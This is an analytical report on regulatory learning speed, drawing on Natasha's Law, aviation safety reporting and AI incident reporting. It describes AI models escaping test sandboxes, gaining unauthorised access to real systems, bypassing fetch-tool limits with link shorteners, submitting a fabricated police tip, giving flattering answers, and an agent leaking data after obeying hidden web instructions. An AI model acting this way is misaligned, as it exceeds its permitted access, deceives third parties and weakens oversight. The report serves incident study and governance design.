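# How fast regulators learn from incidents, and what that means for governing AI

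## The problem: how regulators learn from things that go wrong

An institution's learning speed is how quickly after an incident it brings into force a rule that addresses the cause. An incident is an event in which a system, such as a railway, a food counter or a computer program, caused harm or broke a limit that someone had set for it. Regulators have always learned from incidents, but usually slowly. Their speed matters more now because governments want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), whose abilities change within months and whose failures nobody can list beforehand.

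A British food-labelling case is fairly typical of how fast regulators learn. On 17 July 2016 Natasha Ednan-Laperouse, a teenager, collapsed on a flight to Nice and died of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. She had eaten a baguette from the chain Pret A Manger that had sesame in the dough but no list of ingredients on the packet. This was legal because shops did not have to list ingredients on food they made, packed and sold on the same premises. According to The Grocer, a trade magazine, a council food safety officer had visited the branch five months earlier and found nothing wrong with its allergy information, although Pret had reportedly received six complaints about similar reactions in the year before the death.

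On 8 October 2018 the coroner, an official who investigates unexplained deaths, issued a report to Pret, the environment department (Defra) and others (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Natasha Ednan-Laperouse*, 2018). He pointed to the labelling gap and warned of further deaths (ITV News, *Pret A Manger should take action to prevent future deaths, coroner says*, 2018). The government published amending regulations in September 2019 (summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing in *Natasha's law food labelling amendments published*, 2019). The Food Standards Agency allowed for a two-year transition, and on 1 October 2021 Defra announced that shops now had to print full ingredients on such food (*Natasha's Law comes into force*, 2021).

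The rule took effect more than five years after the death. More than two of those years passed before the coroner reported, and two more gave food businesses notice of the change. Settling and drafting the rule took less than a year. In early October 2018, three years before the law required full labels, Pret promised to put them on all its products.

### What a regulator does

The Institute for Government, a think tank, defines regulation broadly in *What is regulation?* as the use of rules, incentives and penalties to change how people and organisations behave. A regulator sets standards, checks whether people meet them, and acts against those who don't. In Britain, ministers and local councils do some of this, and parliament has handed much of the rest to specialist bodies. The Institute counted 116 of these bodies in March 2024.

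Four legal activities are easily confused, and the regulation of a café shows how they differ. *Legislation* is parliament passing an Act, such as one that forbids the sale of unsafe food and authorises ministers to set the detailed requirements. *Rulemaking* is a minister or agency using that authority to issue a general rule for the future, such as a requirement that every wrapped sandwich carry a list of ingredients with the 14 major allergens highlighted. (British lawyers call such rules secondary legislation, and the 2019 labelling regulations are an example.) *Administration* is the day-to-day running of the scheme, such as a council officer inspecting the café's kitchen. *Adjudication* is deciding a case between particular parties, such as a court ruling on whether the café sold a mislabelled sandwich on a given day.

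The distinction between rulemaking and adjudication is sharpest in American law. *Fundamental Concepts*, a chapter of the US Attorney General's 1947 manual on the new Administrative Procedure Act, treats the distinction as fundamental to the whole statute. Rulemaking concerns future conduct and depends on policy, while adjudication concerns past conduct or present rights and often depends on disputed facts and on which witness to believe. So in rulemaking, the officer who runs a hearing may consult anyone on the agency's staff, but in formal adjudication that officer must personally write the first decision, and staff who investigated or prosecuted the case may not help decide it.

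The boundaries between categories such as adjudication and administration differ from one legal system to another. The American *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, puts licensing under adjudication, though most licensing is routine office work and fits more naturally under administration.

The distinction matters for learning because each activity shows officials different things. The council officer at Pret compared the shop with the rule and found that it complied, but even a careful inspection of that kind can't reveal a gap in the rule itself. The coroner could describe the gap but had no power to close it, and the ministers who had that power hadn't been in the shop or at the inquest. Some of the five years went on passing information between people who each knew only part of the problem.

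### What frontier AI is, and why regulators struggle to see into it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. Such a model is a large mathematical network that a computer has tuned on large amounts of text and other data. An agent is a model that can act, for example by running programs or using websites over many steps. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) why governments find these systems opaque. Programmers write ordinary software, so after a failure an engineer can trace the fault to something a person wrote. A learning algorithm produces a frontier model, and nobody can yet reliably interpret the result. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers trained an existing model further on examples of insecure code. The model wrote insecure code,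 as expected, but it also advised a user who was unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

Secrecy makes this worse. A car regulator can buy a car and take it apart, but the methods behind the leading models stay inside a few private companies. The companies don't know everything that matters either. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that the designers of a general-purpose tool cannot test it in every use that buyers will find for it. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of these companies.) In July 2026, models from OpenAI, another of these companies, escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to European regulators (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*).

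### The pacing problem

Technology changes faster than law, and legal scholars call the resulting gap the pacing problem. Hadfield and Clark credit the idea to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote about it in 2011. Part of the gap is deliberate, because people need to know what the law will be next year. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, acknowledge that political thinkers have long seen stable legislation as a condition of due process. The drawback is that lawmakers tend to leave a law unchanged for five or ten years, or for good, while expert knowledge about generative AI can go out of date within months. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, calls this habit "regulate-and-forget" in *Regulating for the future*. Its members remain weak at evaluating rules once they are in force.

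The European Union's AI Act is the standard example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with duties that depended on what an AI system was for, so a system for medical diagnosis would carry heavier duties than one for entertainment. Then in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could help with a diagnosis, write a story or produce software, depending on what the user typed. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) argues that even a generous reading of the draft could not have solved the problem, because the draft sorted systems by purpose and had no place for one without a designated purpose. The European Parliament responded by adding a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and the Act passed in 2024.

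Legislators could make that repair only because they had not yet passed the Act. Schrepel thinks that if they had passed it before November 2022, its structure would have been built around the wrong idea and hard to change. So passing the law sooner would have made it worse. People usually cite the episode as an example of slow lawmaking, but it counts at least as much against the assumption that what matters is making the first rule early.

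Hadfield and Clark also argue that delay is only part of the problem. Statutes and court judgments are text, and it is hard to turn text into working technical controls on a system that its designers don't fully understand. If they are right, a regulator could shorten every delay in its procedures and still issue rules that engineers cannot apply.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know the harms, but factories, habits and jobs have developed around it, so control has become "costly and slow", in Collingridge's words (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

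History shows that this tension does not make control of technology impossible, as a strict reading would imply. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but much less of an obstacle than it sounds. Societies did clean up cars, even though they began only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. In many of the successes, the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar. Chemists already know what a new factory's smoke will do, for example, whatever the factory makes. In other successes, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, the mechanism was complicated, but a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. The hard cases involve newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend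 on how people respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined.

Frontier AI looks more like the hard cases, because it is general-purpose and its developers cannot fully explain its behaviour. It helps, though, that few organisations build the most advanced systems, as in aviation.

Collingridge also proposed a remedy for his dilemma, though most people who cite him leave it out, as Genus and Stirling complain. He recommended making decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be mistaken. That meant looking for errors continually, keeping several technical options open, and favouring many small units over a few enormous ones. He was mainly concerned with technologies, but the same advice applies to rules. A rule written in ignorance does less damage if somebody is watching for its mistakes and can fix them.

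### Regulatory learning

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser propose roughly this for AI in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). They recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and overlooked the real danger of boiler explosions. AI regulators may well be guarding against the wrong thing too. That isn't a reason to wait, because waiting also shapes what happens. The choice between acting too early and acting too late would look hopeless if a government had only one attempt, but it can try again.

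Regulatory learning, as they use the term, means building revision into the whole life of a rule. Officials gather evidence from the start, compare it with what the rule was supposed to achieve, and adjust the rule. They also want regulators to "learn how to learn", meaning to examine and improve how they revise rules. An earlier paper by the same two scholars, *On the Shoulders of Others*, warns that if countries agree on one set of rules before anyone knows which ends and means are right, they may lock themselves into a bad set, with no neighbour's experience to learn from.

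A rule change counts as learning if evidence about the rule, or about a harm it missed, led to the change. That evidence can just as easily support a stricter rule as a looser one, and it supported a stricter one after Natasha Ednan-Laperouse's death. Learning of this kind is easy to mistake for deregulation, especially now. In autumn 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, parts of which had not yet taken effect, and commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser are uneasy about the certainty on both sides of that dispute, and they defend revision in general without endorsing this one.

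The same test applies to the AI Act's learning instruments. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists these instruments, which include codes of practice, tests in real-world conditions, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a system under a regulator's supervision. If nobody uses the findings from a sandbox to review the rule, the sandbox only gives the firms inside it lighter regulation.

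Regulatory learning also differs from "future-proof" drafting, though both start from the worry that rules go out of date. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) defines future-proof rules as those "designed to endure technological change unchanged". The drafter uses broad principles and avoids naming particular techniques, in the hope that regulators and courts can apply the rules to new technologies. This works well enough when a new technology is a variant of an old one, but it failed with ChatGPT, where the categories themselves were wrong. Schrepel concedes, however, that if officials can alter rules at will, nobody can rely on them, and enforcement may become arbitrary. A procedure for revising rules therefore has to limit officials' discretion as well as help them make changes.

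### The claim, and four doubts about it

If the first rules for a new technology are bound to miss some of its harms, the damage depends on how long those gaps go unfixed. This is the reasoning behind the claim that the quality of AI governance depends on how fast institutions learn as well as on what their first rules say.

Hadfield argues that debates about AI governance focus on the content of rules and neglect the institutions and procedures that produce them. She proposes a national register in which developers would confidentially disclose how they trained their most advanced models, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. Her argument is mainly about what information governments have, and only indirectly about how fast regulators learn. But a regulator that lacks information about a technology will be late to notice when something has gone wrong.

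The claim includes the word "partly" because rapid revision of a rule that nobody enforces achieves nothing, and a sound first rule may need little revision. The claim also rests on two premises that could be false. The first is that incidents provide usable information about later ones, which is less certain for AI than for sesame because next year's model may fail in ways that this year's could not. The second is that the design of institutions substantially affects the delay.

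There are four main doubts. First, rules made in haste are often bad, which is the worry behind the food lawyer Dominic Watkins's article *Pret A Manger tragedies should not provoke a rush to legislate*. Second, a body that runs an activity, judges disputes about it and writes its rules may learn quickly, but concentrating power in this way is dangerous. Third, political will may matter more than institutional design, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser themselves observe that agreement on rules is hard to win and that institutions tend to favour stability over revision. Fourth, some harms leave no chance to try again, and even *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, which recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, treats extreme and unlikely catastrophes as a separate challenge.

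## What learning speed is and how to measure it

The path from an incident to a working rule has seven steps. The incident occurs, someone detects it, an authority hears of it, someone works out the cause, a rule takes effect, firms comply, and somebody reviews whether the rule works. The time between one step and the next is a lag, and it can be long. An institution learns faster when the sum of the lags from the incident to the rule taking effect is smaller. The later steps also matter, because harm continues until firms comply and a bad rule stays in place until somebody reviews it.

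A false tip to Philadelphia police shows why it helps to separate the steps. Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the police department's website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. The tip went to spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published an account two days later.

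Detection took 72 days and reporting took nine. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, but slow detection and slow reporting have different remedies. A law requiring companies to report within a day of detection would have saved eight days. Shortening the 72 days would have required somebody at Anthropic to check the test records sooner. The police had held the tip since July, but they had no way of knowing that a machine had written it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the episode points to "at least three different clocks".

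In the sesame case, detection took no time, and most of the lag came from establishing the cause and giving shops notice of the new rule. Two regulators with the same total lag may therefore need different reforms.

Anthropic traced the false tip to a gap in what it had forbidden the model to do. ABC News reports that the model was not allowed to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but the company had not forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This quick correction probably removes the cause at Anthropic, but it isn't a rule, because it binds no other developer and Anthropic can reverse it at any time. Pret's early promise to label all its products was a correction of the same kind.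 Any record of an incident should date such corrections separately, since they can end much of the harm long before a regulator acts.

### Learning and mere reaction

A response to an incident counts as learning only if it addresses the cause, so an authority can respond quickly without learning anything. If Philadelphia had fined Anthropic or blocked its models from the police website, the gap in the instructions would have remained, and another company's model could have sent the same sort of tip a week later. A fine may push a company to find the cause and learn from it, but the regulator would still know no more than before.

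Learning can be shallow or deep, a distinction that the organisational theorist Chris Argyris developed with Donald Schön. Argyris held that an organisation learns to the extent that it finds and corrects errors. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) gives the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. This is *single-loop learning*, because nobody questions the setting. In *double-loop learning*, somebody asks whether 68 degrees is the right temperature. Under Argyris and Schön's 1978 definition, quoted in the online profile *Chris Argyris*, double-loop learning corrects an error by changing an organisation's "underlying norms, policies and objectives".

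Most regulatory enforcement is single-loop learning, which corrects errors under the existing rules. A food officer who makes a shop add a missing label is doing this. When ministers ended the exemption for food packed on the premises, they changed the rule that the officer enforces, which is double-loop learning.

Anthropic had the same choice on a smaller scale. It could have added forms to the list of things the model must not do, but a longer list would probably have missed something else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of unintended action, including using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Cutting off the live web was closer to double-loop learning, because it dropped the assumption that these tests could safely run on real websites if the instructions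 were good enough.

Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop learning, often without realising it. People correct errors much more readily when the correction threatens nobody than when it would get a department into trouble. He once advised a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry, and he helped them get both. A year later certain errors had disappeared, but the new system hid the more difficult ones. A regulator that answers every incident with another reporting form could also remove some errors while hiding harder ones. The theory is more useful as a warning than as evidence of a measured tendency, because, according to the profile, Argyris and his associates did the great majority of the research on it.

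Unlike a newspaper's managers, the people in a regulatory system who see an error often cannot change the rule, as with the coroner in the sesame case. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* divides those involved in the EU's AI Act into three levels. Companies that build or use AI systems are at the bottom and produce the evidence. National authorities and the EU's AI Office are in the middle, where they enforce the rules on companies and pass evidence upwards. The European Commission is at the top, and the paper treats it as the only body that can start a rule change. One company's experience is too little evidence to prompt a change, so evidence has to accumulate on the way up. If that is right, part of the lag is time spent waiting for more incidents.

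Measuring speed alone captures none of this. A regulator that issues many small amendments within weeks will look fast even if it never changes a category that was wrong from the start, as the purpose-based categories in the draft AI Act were. A measure of learning speed should therefore include what each rule changed as well as when it took effect.

### What a delay costs

The cost of a lag depends mostly on how fast people take up the technology. Suppose a product causes harm at a rate of r units a month when the first incident occurs, and use of it doubles every D months. If each use stays equally harmful, the rate after t months is r × 2^(t/D). Adding up the harm over a lag of L months gives:

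harm during the lag = r × (D / ln 2) × (2^(L/D) − 1)

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The table compares three rates of growth, with r set at one unit a month.

| Lag | Use stays constant | Use doubles every 12 months | Use doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 12 months | 12 | 17 | 26 |
| 36 months | 36 | 121 | 545 |

Growth in use hardly matters when the lag is three months, but it matters more than anything else when the lag is three years. If use doubles every six months, tripling the lag from one year to three multiplies the harm by 21, and just over half of the three-year total falls in the last six months. Taking one month off a 36-month lag avoids about 60 units of harm, compared with about four for a 12-month lag. A month saved in detection, diagnosis or drafting reduces the total equally, so a regulator should cut time wherever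 it is easiest to save.

The formula assumes that the rule ends the harm completely, which real rules seldom do. It also requires L to run until firms comply, which may be later than the date the rule takes effect. And it assumes that use doubles steadily for three years, growing 64-fold, which few products manage.

The assumption that each use stays equally harmful is doubtful too, because developers fix faults as they go. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared press-reported incidents involving self-driving cars with the miles the cars drove in California between December 2020 and November 2024. Incidents per million miles tended to fall, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance. Where a product gets safer with experience, harm grows more slowly than use and the figures in the table are too high. The formula works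 well for comparing lags but much less well for predicting how much harm a particular product will do.

### Why the lag is hard to measure

The easiest way to measure learning speed is to take some well-known rules, find the incident behind each one and count the months between them. This makes regulators look faster than they are, because it leaves out incidents that never led to a rule. Suppose four of ten incidents lead to rules, after one, two, two and three years, and the other six have led to none after a decade. The measured lag would average two years, even though most of the incidents produced no rule.

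Medical statisticians have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they keep those patients in the calculation. The simplest equivalent for regulators is to report the share of incidents that led to a rule within a fixed time. In the imaginary sample, that is three out of ten within two years. Without a correction like this, regulators will always seem to have responded quickly to recent incidents. For example, any rule that existed by early December 2026 in response to an incident in July 2026 must have taken less than five months.

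Other incidents never enter a sample because nobody detected them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs from its past cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. ABC News reports that the company found three in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Without OpenAI's disclosure, those three might well have stayed unknown and been missing from any record of regulatory lags.

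Researchers can also get the end date of a lag wrong by counting guidance as law. In October 2026 three US federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Counting this document as the rule would give the Philadelphia tip a lag of only about three months. But the practices are voluntary, as Hoefer notes, so a developer can ignore them. Guidance may still change what careful companies do, so it is worth recording under a separate heading.

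The starting date causes the most argument. In the sesame case, the clock could start with the death in July 2016 or with the first of the complaints that Pret had reportedly received in the year before, which would make the lag up to a year longer. The Hugging Face breach also has several possible starting dates. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, as Arnold and Llerena recount in a commentary first published by Lawfare, and OpenAI revealed five days later that the agent ran on OpenAI's models. The breach itself happened before both announcements.

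These disputes can also be about blame. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks for a second time whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a security firm, noticed anything odd in the test environments before 23 July, particularly unexpected outbound network traffic. The office also asks who was responsible for reviewing the logs. If someone did notice, the total lag stays the same, but part of it moves from detection to reporting. A regulator would treat missing a problem, which is a technical weakness, quite differently from seeing it and not telling anyone, which is a failure of management or candour.

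### Tracking classes of incident instead of single ones

Epidemiologists have long worked with late and incomplete reports. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not count cases exactly, so they judged which phase an outbreak had reached and matched their measures to it. Abraham and colleagues propose doing the same for classes of AI incidents, such as deepfake fraud.

Their scheme has six phases. A class begins with no evidenced occurrence, which may only mean that nobody has looked. Scattered cases move it to rare occurrence. If incidents then grow faster than use of the technology, the class is in rapid expansion, and if they settle at a high level with no effective controls, it is endemic and unmitigated. Controls can bring it down to endemic and mitigated, and eventually to rare and mitigated. A class can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. The researchers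 suggest little more than watching during the early phases, and an immediate investigation during rapid expansion.

To place a class, the researchers start from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that relies mainly on press reports. They then correct for late reporting, divide by some measure of use, and allow for bursts of media attention. The correction for late reporting can be large. Reports of self-driving incidents arrived 170 days late on average, though a few very late ones account for much of that, and their fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day.

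Self-driving cars allowed a proper test of the press-based database, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. The researchers classified each month from 2019 to early 2025 twice, once from the press-based database and once from the official collision reports. The two classifications agreed 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The press covered at most four incidents in any month, while the official count reached 22.

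This result is a serious problem for measuring regulators with press-based data, and the researchers accept it. They conclude that a formula cannot assign the phases and that panels of experts should do so, using the data as one input. To show that this could work, they read the press reports and picked out three turning points in California: the first incident involving a Waymo car in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in 2023. Their reading seems sensible, but it is weak evidence for expert panels because the researchers did it themselves and already had the official record. The turning points also reflect where companies put cars on the road more than how dangerous the cars were.

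Measurement still depends heavily on judgement, as with deepfakes, which nobody has to report. The raw count of deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the researchers adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, the break in the trend came in March 2022. They estimated availability from the popularity of eight programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, a crude measure. Deepfakes met the full six-phase criteria for the endemic and mitigated phase, but the researchers labelled them unmitigated because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level.

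Phases could nonetheless improve the measurement of learning speed. An analyst could count the months from the start of rapid expansion until controls visibly contain the harm. A class for which no regulator made an effective rule would stay in the sample as unmitigated, whereas a study of successful rules would omit it. The starting date would still be disputable, and for deepfakes it would shift by most of a year depending on whether the analyst used the raw or the adjusted series.

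Better data would help more than better statistics. The researchers want incident reports to be compulsory, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Such a law would have to specify whether the deadline runs from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it and 81 days after its model sent it. That would meet the 15-day deadline if counted from discovery, but miss every deadline if counted from when the tip was sent.

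## Incident reports, databases and investigations

Before an authority can fix a rule, it has to learn that something went wrong and why. Four instruments help it do this. Under *mandatory reporting*, companies must tell a regulator about certain events by a deadline. In *confidential voluntary reporting*, people who were there, such as pilots, report to a body that promises to keep their names secret. *Public databases* collect incidents that journalists have already written about. In an *independent investigation*, a body that doesn't regulate the industry works out what caused an event and recommends changes.

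Mandatory reports and databases mainly help an authority hear of incidents sooner, while investigations help it understand them. Voluntary reports can do some of both, because the person who made a mistake can often explain it, sometimes before the same mistake has hurt anyone.

### How aviation hears about near misses

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

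The earlier flight was a *near miss*, an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. It offered most of the same lesson as the later crash, without any deaths. The pilots of one airline learned it, but for six weeks nobody was responsible for passing it on to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975, five months after the crash. By August it had agreed that the space agency NASA would collect the reports instead, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, says the FAA had realised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA still funds it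 and NASA still runs it, as NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* explains. The analysts are mostly former controllers, mechanics and pilots, and NASA does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline.

Suppose a pilot drifts off the assigned altitude without harm. The pilot sends NASA a form with a separate strip for name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. An analyst deletes anything else in the report that might identify the pilot. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA without giving names. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation forbids it from using them in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards with the names attached.

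The receipt matters because the FAA may hear of the same mistake from somebody else and record a violation. Even then, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the mistake or of becoming aware of it. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or signs that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no violations in the previous five years.

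A *safe harbour* is a promise that reporting an incident will not itself lead to a penalty, or will reduce any penalty. The aviation system offers both protections. The FAA may not use a report against the pilot who filed it, and it waives the penalty if it discovers the reported mistake independently.

NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. Most no longer come directly from the people involved. In its *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines would forward from their own internal schemes. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

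How much anyone learns from these reports is harder to establish. NASA says they contributed considerably to the *sterile cockpit rule* of 1981, which bars crews from nonessential activity during critical parts of a flight. It also traces the collision-avoidance equipment in airliners to them. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, about one for every 280 reports, but the recipients don't have to act on them. These claims come from an anniversary tribute by the people who run the system, who concede that nobody can know how many accidents it prevented.

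The number of reports is a poor measure of whether flying is getting safer, because a rise may reflect more mistakes or more trust in the reporting system. In a review of a similar scheme for business aviation, ACSF (2026), a charter safety foundation, found the scheme's data good for locating risk but not yet good enough to measure how far risk had changed. NASA (2017) described its own system as a way to pick up sometimes "weak" signals and generate hypotheses. Others still have to test those hypotheses and change the rules.

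### Compulsory reports for automated cars

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under the conditions they were designed for. It also covers "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

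Under the current version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, in force since June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the car struck a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Companies with automated driving systems must also report within five days any crash that left a vehicle needing a tow, and must report many less serious crashes monthly. Before 2021, NHTSA relied mostly on quarterly reports of deaths and injuries that someone had already blamed on a defect. Those reports didn't identify which cars had automated systems.

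Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency extended the deadline. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly and immediately about particularly noteworthy crashes.

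So the tighter deadline had shortened the reporting lag but had not shortened the total lag by much. The 24-hour deadline that Abraham and colleagues want for the worst AI incidents could fail in the same way, unless the authority that receives the reports has somebody ready to act on them. Still, NHTSA kept a five-day limit because evidence may disappear if it waits longer.

Reviewing the reports would take only three or four analysts working full time, by NHTSA's estimates. The agency expects 9,574 reports a year, and estimates that three quarters take 15 minutes each to review and the rest about two hours, for a total of some 6,600 hours. This covers only initial screening, which is the order's purpose. The reports contain enough information for an analyst to pick out crashes that deserve a proper investigation, and NHTSA says that reports about Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations.

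The weak point is that the deadline starts only when a company receives notice of a crash. Cars with automated driving systems usually send detailed data back to the company. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good data connections may therefore report more crashes than one without them, even if its cars are no more dangerous. A manufacturer that cares about its public record also has some reason not to look hard for crashes. Companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so readers cannot tell from the figures which system crashes most often.

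The order also leaves out near misses. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice answering public comments, objects that reports of near misses, or of automated systems avoiding a crash, would add to companies' burden. A rule like this would not have required a report on the flight that just missed the mountain in 1974.

The number of reports is a poor reason to exclude near misses, because NASA processes about thirteen times as many reports as NHTSA expects, for roughly four times what NHTSA spends on its initial review. It is harder to decide what counts as a near miss. Pilots report events that frightened them or seemed likely to happen again, but a car that brakes for a cyclist can't judge whether the event is worth reporting. Someone would have to define a near miss in advance, and a loose definition could leave analysts with too many reports of ordinary braking.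 The same problem would arise with AI agents, which constantly run into their limits, usually without causing harm.

### Databases compiled from the press

Nobody is required to report most AI failures, and no agency collects reports of them as NASA does for aviation, so researchers rely heavily on the news. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that aviation and nuclear power systematically recorded their failures, while AI had no equivalent. The OECD runs a separate AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches reputable news outlets for reports of harm.

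The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the OECD's monitor shows an even sharper rise since January 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats these figures as signs of a trend, not as a complete count. They may be unreliable even as signs of a trend, given how poorly press reports matched the official record of self-driving collisions in California.

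The two databases also define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm, while the OECD's definition requires harm to have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled how to count a failure that recurs. If one faulty model gives the same dangerous advice through fifty companies' apps, that could be one incident or fifty. Analysts need to settle how to count such failures before they can judge whether a new rule worked by comparing incidents in the years before and after it.

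Press-based databases are still useful because they are public and companies can't keep an incident out by declining to report it. Engineers can search them to avoid repeating others' mistakes. But journalists can rarely establish why an AI agent failed. Suppose an agent visits a web page containing hidden instructions, obeys them and sends its user's private data to a stranger. A journalist can report the leak, but to explain it, an investigator would need the agent's activity log (including any reasoning the model wrote down as it worked), technical documentation and details of the tools the agent could use. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that public databases do not systematically record such information, partly because companies consider it sensitive.

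The details matter because different causes need different remedies. If the software failed to filter out malicious instructions, the developer has to improve the filter. If the agent visited a site already known to be dangerous, whoever runs the agent can block the site. Sometimes even the developer cannot be sure of the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem. Outsiders could not have worked that out from news stories. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep the relevant records and give them to investigators on request.

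### Collecting reports without learning from them

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that collecting information about incidents does not by itself enable learning or reduce risk. Their review of existing schemes suggests that this is partly because the people who design report forms disagree about what the forms are for. A report could contain enough detail to establish the cause, or just enough to show that somebody should investigate. NHTSA's order clearly takes the second approach. The European Commission's draft form for AI incidents starts with simple questions about what went wrong and leaves the definitive cause to a later report, while the OECD's asks for detailed causal categories from the outset. An authority that never chooses between these aims could easily receive more reports than it can follow up, with too little detail in them to explain the incidents.

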